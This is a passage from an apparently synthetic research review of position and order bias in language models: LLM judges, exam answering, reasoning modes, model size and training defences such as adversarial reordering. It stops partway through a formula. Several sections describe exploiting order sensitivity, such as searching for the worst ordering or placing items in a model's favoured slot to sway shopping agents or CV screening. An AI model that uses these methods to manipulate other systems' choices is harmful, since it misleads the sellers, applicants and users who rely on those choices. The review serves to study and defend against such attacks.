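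Yagubyan may not have measured a preference for the first slot. The order of the two responses varied at random between repeats, yet on half of the questions GPT-4o mini gave its most common verdict at least 96% of the time. If A refers to the slot, the model nearly always chose the same slot on those questions, whichever response was in it. But A may refer to a particular response, in which case the 21 wins may reflect a preference for the responses from one source. With so few questions, the result is only weak evidence that the bias can reverse.

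*Fragile Preferences* (2025) offers one possible reason why the two studies found advantages for different slots. In it, several models chose between job applicants' CVs and, separately, between colours, which have fewer distracting differences. The models tended to favour the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. The responses in Yagubyan's study were good by the judges' own scores, averaging more than 9 out of 10. The summaries in *BayesJudge* come from a collection published in 2021 and may well be weaker. If so, a preference that depends on quality would favour the first slot in Yagubyan's study and the second in *BayesJudge*, although the two studies also used different prompts.

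### From 4 to 8 billion parameters

Seo's image judges offer the cleanest comparison of size because the two models belong to the same family and were given the same material. Seo gave Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B 300 requests for images of scenes from ten countries. Each request came with three or four finished images, in three rotated orders. Human raters had already scored how well each image met the request, but Seo did not give the models those scores.

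Seo stored the larger model's parameters at lower precision than in the smaller model's main run so that the larger model would fit in memory. When Seo reran the smaller model at the same lower precision, 94.9% of its choices stayed the same, so the difference in precision doesn't explain the results.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the first image shown (27.8% expected by chance) | 48.2% | 27.3% |
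| Requests on which the choice changed with the order | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Gain over a random choice (human ratings, 0 to 1) | 0.044 | 0.097 |

The figure for changed choices by the smaller model comes from its main run, and its other two figures come from the compressed rerun.

The smaller model strongly favored the image in first place. Doubling the parameter count almost eliminated this preference but reduced order instability by only slightly more than a quarter. A platform that could choose the order separately for each request could still change the larger model's choice on 43% of requests. The true share is probably higher, because Seo tried only three orders.

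The smaller model was biased toward the first position, not the letter A. When Seo replaced the letters with arbitrary two-character codes, the model picked the first image in 51.8% of its choices.

Input order also harmed the smaller model's choices more. On requests where a model's choice changed with the order, the image it returned in the original order scored on average 0.030 below a random choice for the smaller model and 0.068 above one for the larger model. When the larger model changed its choice, it more often switched between acceptable images, so its user lost less.

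This comparison covers one pair of models from one family, and Seo added it after seeing the main results. It doesn't show that the first-slot preference generally disappears at 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 8B, a text model of the same size from the same developer, had the largest position bias in the audit by Norman and colleagues.

### Choices that affect people

Input order can push a model towards a plainly worse option, which affects people more directly when the model is selecting an image, a product or an applicant than when it is ranking chatbots for a leaderboard. In one of Seo's examples, a user asks for an image of a Chilean family lunch with children finishing a homemade corn pie. Human raters gave the three images 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83 out of 1. Qwen3-VL-4B chose whichever image came first in each of the three orders, so the user could receive the best or the worst image depending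 on the order.

*Fragile Preferences* suggests that a job applicant would gain from being listed first in a strong field but later in a weaker one. When the models compared three options at once, they also favoured the middle one. Applicants rarely know who else has applied, so they would find it difficult to exploit these biases. The company that runs the screening software could do so more easily, because it sees the whole field and sets the order. It could also disadvantage applicants by accident, for example by always listing CVs by surname.

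The models in that study also preferred certain names, which makes the effect of position harder to measure. If the same name always appears first, a tester can't tell whether a model prefers the name or the slot, so the names must also rotate through the slots.

Shopping agents often have to choose between close candidates, where order affected GPT-5.4's choices most. Competing sellers offer similar products at similar prices, so the customer may lose almost nothing when the agent picks one over another, but the order could decide most of the sales. Even a capable agent that reliably rejects bad products could therefore give sellers a strong incentive to pay for a better position, or to reply first in a market like the one simulated in *Magentic Marketplace*.

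An operator can remove nearly all of the advantage a candidate gets from its position by switching models. Switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash would do this for the advantage of being second in a comparison of summaries, and switching from Qwen3-VL-4B to Qwen3-VL-8B would do it for the advantage of being first among images.

There is little evidence on the latest models. The newest judge in the audit by Norman and colleagues dates from March 2026. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* tested the later Claude Sonnet 5, but on too few items to show whether it is steadier than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

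## Does reasoning before answering remove the weakness?

Reasoning before answering usually makes a model's accuracy depend less on where the correct answer appears, but it doesn't remove the weakness. Some models still lose many points of accuracy when the correct answer moves, especially in languages other than English. A model can also become equally accurate with the correct answer in any position and still change half its answers when the options are reordered.

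### Why reasoning might help

A model that answers directly picks a letter immediately, so a slight preference for A or for the first option listed can decide any question on which it is unsure. If it reasons first, it can work out that the answer is copper and then find the matching letter. By then its own text strongly favours one option, so that slight preference matters less.

However, models don't always work out an answer before considering the options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 question sets, with the answer options either shown before the reasoning starts or left out. It finds that reasoning-focused models are especially good at using the options, for instance by working backwards from them or eliminating unlikely ones. A model that reasons through the options reads them in some order, so that order could influence its reasoning.

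Reasoning doesn't change a model's parameters, so any benefit comes from the extra computation the model does when it writes more tokens. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a question of 100 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000 tokens does about 3.4 × 10¹³ operations. A 70-billion-parameter model that answers the same question with one letter does about 1.4 × 10¹³, less than half as many.

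### Step-by-step prompting

The simplest way to make an ordinary model reason is to ask it to. Li and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their MMLU prompts and measured the fixed-position gap again. They also tried prompts with five demonstrations that included reasoning. The first column below repeats the gaps for direct answers without demonstrations.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, five demonstrations |
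|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 5.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 8.6 points | 3.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | 12.1 points | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points | 1.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
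| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points | 8.1 points |

Without demonstrations, reasoning shrank the gap for six of the eight models, and the average gap fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points, and GPT-5.2's didn't change. Reasoning made more difference than a hundredfold increase in parameters, since Qwen3-1.7B had a smaller gap with reasoning than Qwen3-235B had without it.

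Size may also matter more when models reason. When the Qwen3 models reasoned without demonstrations, the gap shrank with every increase in total parameters, but it did not shrink consistently when they answered directly. Across the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between size and the gap was about −0.85 with reasoning and −0.36 without it. Larger models may make better use of their reasoning, or they may simply get more questions right, which leaves less room for a gap.

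GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception in English. With five demonstrations, its gap was 2.2 points when it answered directly and 8.1 when it reasoned. Li and colleagues describe position bias in this reasoning setting as consistently low, but don't explain the exception. Chance is an unlikely explanation, as it was for the direct answers.

### Reasoning in other languages

The gaps were larger when Li and colleagues used translations of the exam. For each language, they took 25 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 1,425 in all, and asked the models to reason step by step without giving them any examples.

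| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.5 points | 12.8 points | 19.9 points | 20.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.8 points | 10.7 points | 6.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 7.0 points | 18.5 points | 27.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.6 points | 29.5 points | 3.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | 3.1 points | 1.3 points | 6.9 points | 7.0 points |
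| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.6 points | 9.0 points | 12.4 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.8 points | 6.0 points | 6.0 points | 4.1 points |

With samples of this size, a model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would show a gap of about two points by chance alone. Most of DeepSeek-V4's gaps are close to that, but GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B's gap of 29.5 points in Arabic are far larger.

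A small gap in English is therefore a poor guide to the gap in other languages. Qwen3-32B would look almost safe from a blind attack in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, but an attacker who knew its weak position in Arabic could lower its accuracy by nearly 30 points. GPT-5.2's average gap over the four languages was 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's. Li and colleagues report results for these languages only with step-by-step prompting, so the gaps may have been even larger without reasoning.

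### What "nearly immune" covers

Li and colleagues' strongest claim is that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias". They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, both from the same developer, with thinking mode on and off.

On the multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less position bias in thinking mode. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even across positions without thinking mode, so it had little bias to remove. Its accuracy was lower in thinking mode, which Li and colleagues suspect comes from overthinking simple questions. On questions with 20 documents, the models' accuracy was more even across the five placements of the right document in thinking mode. The paper charts these results but doesn't give numbers for the gaps, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

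To find out why thinking helped with documents, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 gave correct answers for more placements with thinking than without it. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 27.7%, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The remaining 33.9% had no clear explanation.

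These explanations are plausible, but they are as much about better reading as about resistance to order. A question qualified for the sample even if the model got it wrong at all five document positions without thinking and right at all five with thinking, in which case position made no difference in either mode. The sample also leaves out any questions on which thinking made the model worse.

The claim reasonably describes fixed-position gaps for two DeepSeek models on exam questions and short collections of documents. The study didn't test pairwise judges or prompts with reordered demonstrations, so the claim doesn't extend to them. It also doesn't extend to an attacker who searches for the worst order. The leading models in Paruchuri and colleagues' test also reasoned before answering, yet they changed their answers on 9% to 13% of questions.

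### Even accuracy with unstable answers

*A, B, C, or Stable?* shows that a model's recall can be similar across positions even when many of its answers change. Recall for a position is the share of questions with the correct answer there that the model gets right. When the paper's Llama model answered directly, the spread in recall between positions was 5.56 and 54.74% of answers changed. With reasoning, the spread fell to 0.81, but 53.25% of answers still changed, and the difference between those two percentages was not statistically significant.

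Reasoning made this model's accuracy nearly even across positions, but its answers still changed about as often when the order changed. This would hinder an attacker who had to choose an order without testing it, but not one who could try several. However, not every changed answer lowers accuracy, and some changes may be ordinary randomness.

Reasoning can even strengthen a preference for one position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models on economic choices, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. In its results, zero means no position bias, and a change of sign means the preferred position reversed.

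| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The study suggests that the written reasoning may rationalise a preference for a position, or make the final choice depend on how the explanation begins. The models' choices also generally became more deterministic, which may account for part of the increase. Qwen3 8B's reversal would still matter to a seller, because the position that helped without reasoning would become a disadvantage with reasoning.

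The type of question may explain much of the contrast with the exam results. By reasoning about an exam question, a model can find the correct answer, which then overrides its preference for a particular answer position. An economic choice may depend on taste, and a model with no firm preference can build an argument for whichever option it considers first. Product choices and close comparisons between job applicants are more like economic choices than exam questions.

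Spending more computation on an answer doesn't always help with long inputs either. Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found that self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, lowered performance on tasks with long inputs. They attribute the loss to position bias that persisted across samples. If every sample neglects the same part of the input, voting won't correct the mistake. The bias was worse with longer inputs and in smaller models.

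### Does longer reasoning bring more bias?

A 2026 study by Wang reports that position bias grows with the length of a model's reasoning, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model with 671 billion parameters, had a bias score of 0.019 across all its answers and 0.071 across the longest quarter. The effects were larger in distilled models with 7 billion parameters.

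Bias scores of this kind can take several forms. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a test of moral judgment for models that read images, uses one that measures how unevenly a model chooses between N options:

score = ½ × (sum of |pᵢ − 1/N| over all options) / (1 − 1/N)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in which the model picks option i. The score is 0 if the model picks all the options equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. If Wang's score works the same way, a score of 0.071 on four-option questions means that only about 5% of the answers would have to change letter to make the choices even, and the overall score of 0.019 means that only about 1.4% would.

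The longest quarter would look more biased on this kind of score even if length had no effect, because answers tend to be spread less evenly across the letters in a smaller sample. A model that picked among four letters at random would score about 0.03 on 1,000 answers and about 0.06 on 250. It would be fairer to compare the longest quarter with random quarters of the same size.

Question difficulty could also explain the link. Hard questions tend to need longer reasoning, and they leave a model less certain. In *Consider, Then Choose*, the less certain the models were when they judged the options one at a time, the more often reordering the options changed their answers. These models did not reason at length, so long reasoning can't have caused this.

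Suppose a model answers 75 easy questions and 25 hard ones. Input order determines 3 of the easy answers and 10 of the hard ones when the model answers directly, but none of the easy answers and 5 of the hard ones when it reasons first. Reasoning reduces the total from 13 to 5, but if the model reasons longest on the hard questions, all 5 fall in the quarter of answers with the longest reasoning. Li and colleagues' result and Wang's could both be true of this model.

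The bias may lengthen the reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared models' immediate guesses with their answers after reasoning. On a Chinese character-counting test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 736 tokens when the two differed more and 557 when they differed less. The increase was at least 21% for every model and test in the comparison. A model whose first guess follows a favoured slot may therefore write more because its reasoning has to overturn that guess. Order affected the length of reasoning in *Tampered ML*.

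Correlations with reasoning length can mislead in the other direction too. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' values distort their numerical estimates. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that conflicted with their values, so the correlation doesn't establish that the extra reasoning prevented bias. *Value Leakage* treats a change in the reasoning-effort setting as better evidence, because the tester chooses the setting independently of the model's first estimate.

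Li and colleagues compared modes of answering, while Wang compared shorter and longer answers. DeepSeek-R1's low overall score also fits the claim that thinking models have little position bias on average. The results would conflict only if making a model reason for longer on the same question increased its bias, and a correlation across different questions can't show that.

### What a matched test would vary

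A matched test would give one model the same questions and orderings at several levels of reasoning, from none to very long, and count the tokens it actually wrote. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) ran a similar test on human-like cognitive biases and found that raising the reasoning limit made Claude reason for longer, but not the other models. None of the four models became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. Claude and GPT-5.1 instead moved further in the direction opposite to the human bias.

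Another way to hold the question constant is to truncate the reasoning. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut chains of reasoning at fixed percentages of their length, gave each partial chain back to a model, and measured the probability of each answer option. Accuracy and commitment to one option rose as the models received more of the chain, mainly because of the chain's relevant content. The study used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion, and two difficult multiple-choice tests.

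Longer reasoning was more accurate in those results, but it can also make a model more committed to a wrong answer. To test for position bias, researchers could generate a reasoning chain for each ordering of the same question, cut each chain at several points, and record the model's answer at each cut. If long reasoning creates the bias, the answers should drift towards the favoured position as the chain continues. If the question's difficulty creates it, the preference should be present in the earliest answers and stay the same or weaken.

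The test should also record worst-order accuracy, using the same number of orderings at every level of reasoning. Some prompts should be rerun in an unchanged order to measure how much answers vary by chance. Repeating the test on models of several sizes from one family would show whether a small model that reasons longer can resist reordering as well as a large one that answers directly.

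## Can the difference between a small and a large model be credited to size?

Only part of the difference can be credited to size. Larger models from the same family usually resist reordering better, but developers rarely change size alone, and a difference in training can matter as much as doubling the number of parameters or more. Some results suggest that size has a separate effect, but no comparison so far isolates it.

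### What changes along with size

If a developer trains its larger model on more text, the larger model may resist reordering better because of the extra text. Conversely, a small model trained for much longer than usual can catch up with a larger one, which hides any benefit of size.

The order of answers in the training data matters too, because a model trained on lists in which the right answer usually comes first can learn to favour first place. *Maya a1* (2026) examines this problem in a model that scores a set of options instead of writing text. It quotes a warning in the training code for a model called Laya. The code keeps each question's options in their original order unless the user turns on shuffling, so the model "can learn a position prior", or a preference for certain positions. In one layout, Laya's scores for five identical options differed by up to 3.59. If the scores convert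 to probabilities in the usual way, the most favoured position was about 36 times as likely as the least favoured one. Training without shuffling could make a model of any size easier to exploit.

When only one of two models has been instruction-tuned, the effect of tuning, good or bad, can be mistaken for an effect of size. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias at successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Its bias measure was 17.8% after the first stage, when the model had learned only to continue text, then roughly doubled after the first round of tuning and passed 50% by the last. This increase happened with no change in the number of parameters, though position bias may not follow the same course.

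Distillation can hide an effect of size, because a small model that learns from a large one may pick up some of its robustness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, suspect something similar in the Qwen2.5 family, where they found smaller differences between sizes than in another family. They point out that larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training data. But distillation doesn't guarantee robustness. A small model can also pick up its teacher's position bias, and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were among the most sensitive to input order in *Order Matters*.

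With mixture-of-experts models, the direction of the trend can depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. In the direct-answer tests by Li and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B had a wider fixed-position gap than the dense Qwen3-8B (8.6 points against 6.6). Qwen3-30B has more parameters in total but uses only about three billion for each token, so it is the smaller model by active parameters, and on that measure the result is consistent with larger models resisting better.

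Comparisons across model generations mix the effect of size with the effects of years of other improvements. The early comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-4 had this problem, as would any test of a small model from 2023 against a large one from 2026.

Commercial models are also hard to compare by size because the provider may insert its own instructions before the user's prompt or let the model reason without showing its reasoning. If the provider does this only for its most expensive model, that model's steadier performance may be credited to size when the extra instructions or reasoning caused it. If the provider does this only for the cheap model, the results may hide a real advantage of the larger one.

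### Instruction tuning at a fixed size

Zong and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had tuned from Llama 2. The table shows accuracy when the attacker can try every ordering of the four options.

| Test and model | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 | 6.2% | 18.3% |
| MMLU, Vicuna | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 | 8.0% | 21.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, Vicuna | 23.4% | 38.8% |

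On MMLU, tuning raised the 7B model's score under attack by 11.9 points, and nearly doubling the parameters without tuning raised it by 12.2. On ARC-Challenge, tuning raised the score slightly more than the extra parameters did (15.5 points against 13.7). Someone who compared the untuned 7B model with the tuned 13B model would find a 20-point difference on MMLU and might credit all of it to size.

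Vicuna's advantage comes partly from its higher accuracy without the attack. On MMLU, Vicuna 7B scored 48.6% and Llama 2 7B scored 40.9%. But the attack also removed a smaller share of Vicuna 7B's accuracy, 63% compared with 85% for Llama 2 7B.

The benefit of tuning depends on the attack. After tuning, the 7B model's fixed-position gap was only slightly smaller, at 25.4 points instead of 29.3, and its best position for the correct answer had moved from A to B. A blind attacker would have had to learn the new preference, but could then have done almost as much damage as before.

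If only four orderings were tested, tuning would appear to make the model worse. In Zong and colleagues' rotation test, Llama 2 7B scored 27.3% and the tuned Vicuna 7B scored 20.2%. Vicuna scored higher in the full search because the rotations had already exposed nearly all the questions it would get wrong under some ordering, while most of Llama 2's remaining correct answers depended on the order of the wrong options.

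### Practice on reordered options

Zong and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B directly on two of the tests. They used the training questions with the options in their usual order for one version, and with the options reordered for another. They trained each version for one pass through the data using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Llama 2 7B | ARC-Challenge, usual order | ARC-Challenge, under attack | MedMCQA, usual order | MedMCQA, under attack |
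|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.0% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 1.6% |
| Trained on usual order | 51.4% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 14.4% |
| Trained on reordered options | 67.6% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 26.1% |

After training on reordered options, the 7B model came close to the 51.5% accuracy that the 70B model, without such training, kept on ARC-Challenge under the same attack. The 7B model also lost a smaller share of its accuracy (29% against 36%). On this test, a short round of training made up for most of a tenfold difference in size.

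The comparison favours the small model, because it was trained on ARC-Challenge's training questions and the 70B model was not. Reordering also gave the small model more training examples than the version trained on the usual order, up to 24 times as many if the training set included all 24 orderings of each question. The extra examples may explain some of the rise in ordinary accuracy from 51.4% to 67.6%.

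The result is clearer on the medical questions, where training on reordered options raised ordinary accuracy by less than two points over the usual training but raised accuracy under attack by almost 12 points. Higher ordinary accuracy therefore can't explain most of the gain under attack.

### Training against the worst order

A model that resists reordering only on tests it has practised for is of limited use. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models on 13 tasks and tested them on four others. Their method, called PEARL, turns the learned attack described earlier into a training opponent. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error over whatever orderings the training data happens to contain. PEARL tries to lower the error in the worst ordering, by repeating these steps:

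1. The attacking network scores the harm of swapping each pair of demonstrations, as it does in the attack.
2. A standard procedure makes all the scores positive, then rescales the rows and columns of the score table in turn until each adds up to 1. The table now gives the weight for putting each demonstration in each position. With two demonstrations, for instance, it might give 75% to swapping them and 25% to leaving them alone.
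3. The procedure adds some random noise and sharpens the weights until nearly all of the weight falls on one ordering.
4. The language model reads the demonstrations in that order, and the training program measures how improbable it finds the correct response. This is its loss.
5. The program adjusts the attacking network to make the loss larger. After one or more such adjustments, it adjusts the language model to make the loss smaller.

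In symbols, if θ stands for the language model's parameters and φ for the attacking network's, the training looks for

min over θ of max over φ of [L(θ, φ) − βH(φ)]

L is the loss. H is high when the network blends several demonstrations together instead of choosing an order, and β sets the penalty for blending. Without the penalty, the network could raise the loss by feeding the model a meaningless blend. After training, the developer discards the network and keeps the language model, so answering a question takes no more computation than before.

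The training used only 1,950 examples and 246 steps on a single GPU. With four demonstrations, it raised Llama-3-8B's worst-order ROUGE-L score on the new tasks from 30.6 to 39.6. The average score also rose, from 59.7 to 63.1, so part of the gain came from better answers in general. But the drop from average to worst order also shrank, from 29.1 points to 23.5.

Randomly shuffling the demonstrations during training raised the worst-order score by only 1.2 points, to 31.8, and lowered the average. This seems to conflict with the large gain Llama 2 got from training on reordered options. The results probably differ because random shuffling covers few of the possible orders of each example, most of them harmless, while Zong and colleagues covered many orders and tested on the same kind of question. PEARL concentrates its training on the harmful orders.

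With four demonstrations, PEARL training raised Llama 2 7B's worst-order score from 19.9 to 31.6, almost level with the 33.2 of Llama 2 13B after ordinary training. When both models had PEARL training, the 13B model scored 40.2, so the difference between them narrowed from 13.3 points to 8.6.

PEARL didn't close the gap between model families. Llama 2 13B trained with PEARL still scored lower than Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B did with ordinary training (50.4 and 46.5).

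### Equal accuracy, different size

Larger and smaller models usually differ in accuracy, but in a few of Zong and colleagues' results they match. Vicuna 7B and WizardLM-13B, both tuned models, each scored 48.6% on MMLU in the original order. Under attack, the 7B model's accuracy fell to 18.1% and the 13B model's to 15.9%. They also matched on ARC-Challenge, at about 58%, and the smaller model again did slightly better under attack (23.4% against 21.1%).

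GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B also had nearly equal MMLU accuracy, at 64.8% and 64.7%. Under attack, accuracy fell to 40.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33.2% for Llama 2 70B, so equally accurate models can differ considerably in their resistance. This comparison can't isolate the effect of size because OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5 Turbo's parameter count. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had the wider fixed-position gap (17.3 points against 5.0), which means it was more vulnerable to attacks that use one fixed position, even though it was less vulnerable to attacks that search for the worst order.

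Smaller models sometimes resist attacks better than larger ones. InternLM-20B was slightly less accurate than Llama 2 70B on ARC-Challenge but more accurate under attack, at 54.4% against 51.5%. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, swapping the two answers lowered InternLM-20B's accuracy by only 2.3 points, to 82.9%, while Llama 2 70B fell to 56.2%. InternLM-7B lost 39.4 points on the same test. Such a steep improvement from 7B to 20B looks more like the result of a difference in training, perhaps on similar questions, than a gradual effect of size.

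These pairs show that size alone doesn't determine resistance, but they can't show that size has no effect. The two models in each pair come from different developers or were tuned with different recipes, and a better recipe could easily outweigh a benefit from extra parameters.

### The case for a real effect of size

Comparisons within a model family are more useful here because the models have more in common. Size helped when the tuning stayed the same, as with the two Vicuna models, and when both models had PEARL training. The Qwen3.5-VL results reported earlier are also consistent with this, since changed answers fell as size increased across the five models.

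Higher accuracy explains some of the larger models' advantage, but probably not all. Llama 2 13B scored 61.8% on ARC-Challenge and Llama 2 70B scored 64.7% on the harder MMLU, so they were about equally accurate. After a search through the 24 orderings of the answer options, the 13B model scored 21.6% and the 70B model scored 33.2%. The difference was smaller between two models with lower accuracy. Llama 2 7B fell from 40.9% to 6.2% on MMLU, and the 13B model fell from 39.8% to 7.4% on the medical test. In both comparisons the larger model kept a bigger share of its correct answers, which accuracy alone would not explain. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests in each comparison differ in subject and in how similar their options are.

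Other within-family results are less regular. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) swapped the two options in a test of instruction following and compared each base model's accuracy before and after. Accuracy changed by 3.1 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.1 for the 8B model, 8.6 for the 14B model and 0.1 for the 235B model. Among the Gemma 3 models, it changed by 1.4 points at 4B, 1.6 at 12B and 0.1 at 27B. The largest model in each family changed least, but the change did not shrink steadily with size. These figures are changes in average accuracy, not counts of changed answers.

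### A related study of prompt formatting

The widest recent survey of size and stability covers formatting, not the order of items. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU. They changed details such as "Answers:" to "ANSWERS:" or "A." to "A)", but left the options in place. Throughout the paper, "order" means the number of words in an interaction, a combination of words that jointly influences the answer. In one additional test, they rearranged the wording of instructions. In their example, they moved the phrase "From The X-Files" to the front of a sentence but kept the list of characters to choose from in its original order.

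They hid different combinations of words from the model to estimate how much each combination pushed it towards the correct answer. They then scored how much these estimates differed between two formats. A score of 0 means every combination's influence stayed the same, and the maximum of 2 means each one reversed direction or vanished. The score can detect a change inside the model even when its answer doesn't change.

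The following scores are for ARC.

| Family | Scores from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, tuned (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B) | 1.684, 1.676, 1.606, 1.565, 1.454, 1.430, 1.268 |
| Llama 2, base (7B, 13B, 70B) | 1.716, 1.628, 1.507 |
| OLMo 2, tuned (1B, 7B, 13B, 32B) | 1.739, 1.629, 1.631, 1.623 |
| First OLMo, base (1B, 7B) | 1.632, 1.699 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that sensitivity systematically decreases with size within a series. This holds for Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. In OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, nearly all of the decrease occurs between 1B and 7B. In the first OLMo family, the larger model was more sensitive.

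The same survey shows that factors other than size can have large effects. Instruction tuning lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 1.655 to 1.473, almost as large a drop as the tenfold increase in size produced in Llama 2. Newer generations weren't reliably less sensitive. The tuned Qwen2 7B scored 1.368, but its successor, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 1.565. Comparing Qwen2 7B with Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 1.430, would therefore suggest that size makes models more sensitive, although sensitivity falls with size within both generations.

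Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. The tuned Qwen3-30B, with three billion active parameters, scored 1.580, against 1.483 for the dense Qwen3-4B. Qin and colleagues think a small change in format may send the text to different experts. Reordering items could plausibly do the same, but they didn't test that.

### An analogy from other attacks

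Howe and colleagues studied attacks that add a string of harmful tokens to the end of a prompt. Among models without special safety training, larger ones were more resistant on some tasks but not others. The benefit of size was clearer when the researchers trained the models against the attacks. Larger models then needed fewer examples to learn a defence, though they used more computation.

If the same holds for input order, size may matter mostly because it makes training against bad orderings more effective. The PEARL results give little support to this, since the 7B Llama 2 model gained more than the 13B one (11.7 points against 7.0), though it also had more room to improve. Adding a string of tokens is very different from rearranging a list, so the analogy is only a reason to test size and training together.

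### What a fair test would look like

The models for a better test already exist. *Pythia* (2023) describes a suite of models that share a basic design and were trained on the same data in the same order. The suite has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The OLMo developers have released copies of their models from many points during training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists 37 early copies of OLMo-2 1B, up to about 76 billion training tokens, and uses 20 copies of OLMo-3 7B, up to about 10 trillion. A tester could use Pythia to vary size while keeping the data fixed, and the OLMo copies to vary the amount of training data while keeping size fixed.

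We found no tests that reorder options, demonstrations or documents across different sizes of Pythia or OLMo. Qin and colleagues come closest with their OLMo results, but they changed the formatting rather than the order.

Pythia is an old and fairly weak family, so a tester would learn little about it from hard exam questions. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by training each size on simple classification tasks, where small and large models reached similar accuracy. A tester could do the same for input order by training every size on tasks with short lists, using the same examples in the same random orders. This training could itself remove much of the sensitivity to order, so the tester should also measure the models without this training, on tasks they can do from a few demonstrations.

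Howe and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model had first answered correctly, which excludes mistakes the model made without the attack. For input order, the first ordering should be random for each question, because otherwise a model that favours A would gain from a test where A is correct too often. Howe and colleagues repeated their classification training with at least three random seeds, which shows how much two models of the same size can differ by chance.

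The choice of ordering can change the gap between models. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a smaller model that reads images beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on a jigsaw task. Reversing the options cut its net advantage from +30 to +9, mainly because the larger model's accuracy rose by nine percentage points. The smaller model stayed ahead in every ordering tested, but if the paper had reported only one, the choice could have tripled the apparent gap. A fair test would therefore run both models on the same large set of orderings and report accuracy on the worst ordering as well as the average.

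*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices moved further towards the start of the list as the number of candidates grew, so a result for four options may not hold for a list of 160.

The tester could keep random variation out of the result by having the models always choose the most probable answer, as Ok and colleagues do with the open models in their study. They analyse closed models separately because those can answer a repeated prompt differently.

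A tester can separate the effect of size from that of accuracy by comparing copies of the models saved during training. Suppose a 1B model reaches 60% random-order accuracy late in training and a 7B model reaches it early. If both score 30% in the worst order, the 7B model's later advantage probably comes from making fewer errors overall. If the 7B copy scores 40%, size may have helped in some other way. But the early 7B copy was trained on less text, so the tester would need several pairs, including some trained on equal amounts of text, before crediting the ten-point difference to size.

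## What makes order matter inside a model, and what removes it?

Reordering a prompt changes the calculations inside a language model. A larger model may learn to produce the same answer anyway, but the standard design doesn't guarantee this. Some remedies do guarantee that the answer doesn't depend on the order in which items arrive, either by changing the model's architecture or by having the operator control the order.

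### Two options in a small model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token i, the model scores every token j that i may draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of those tokens' representations:

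score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

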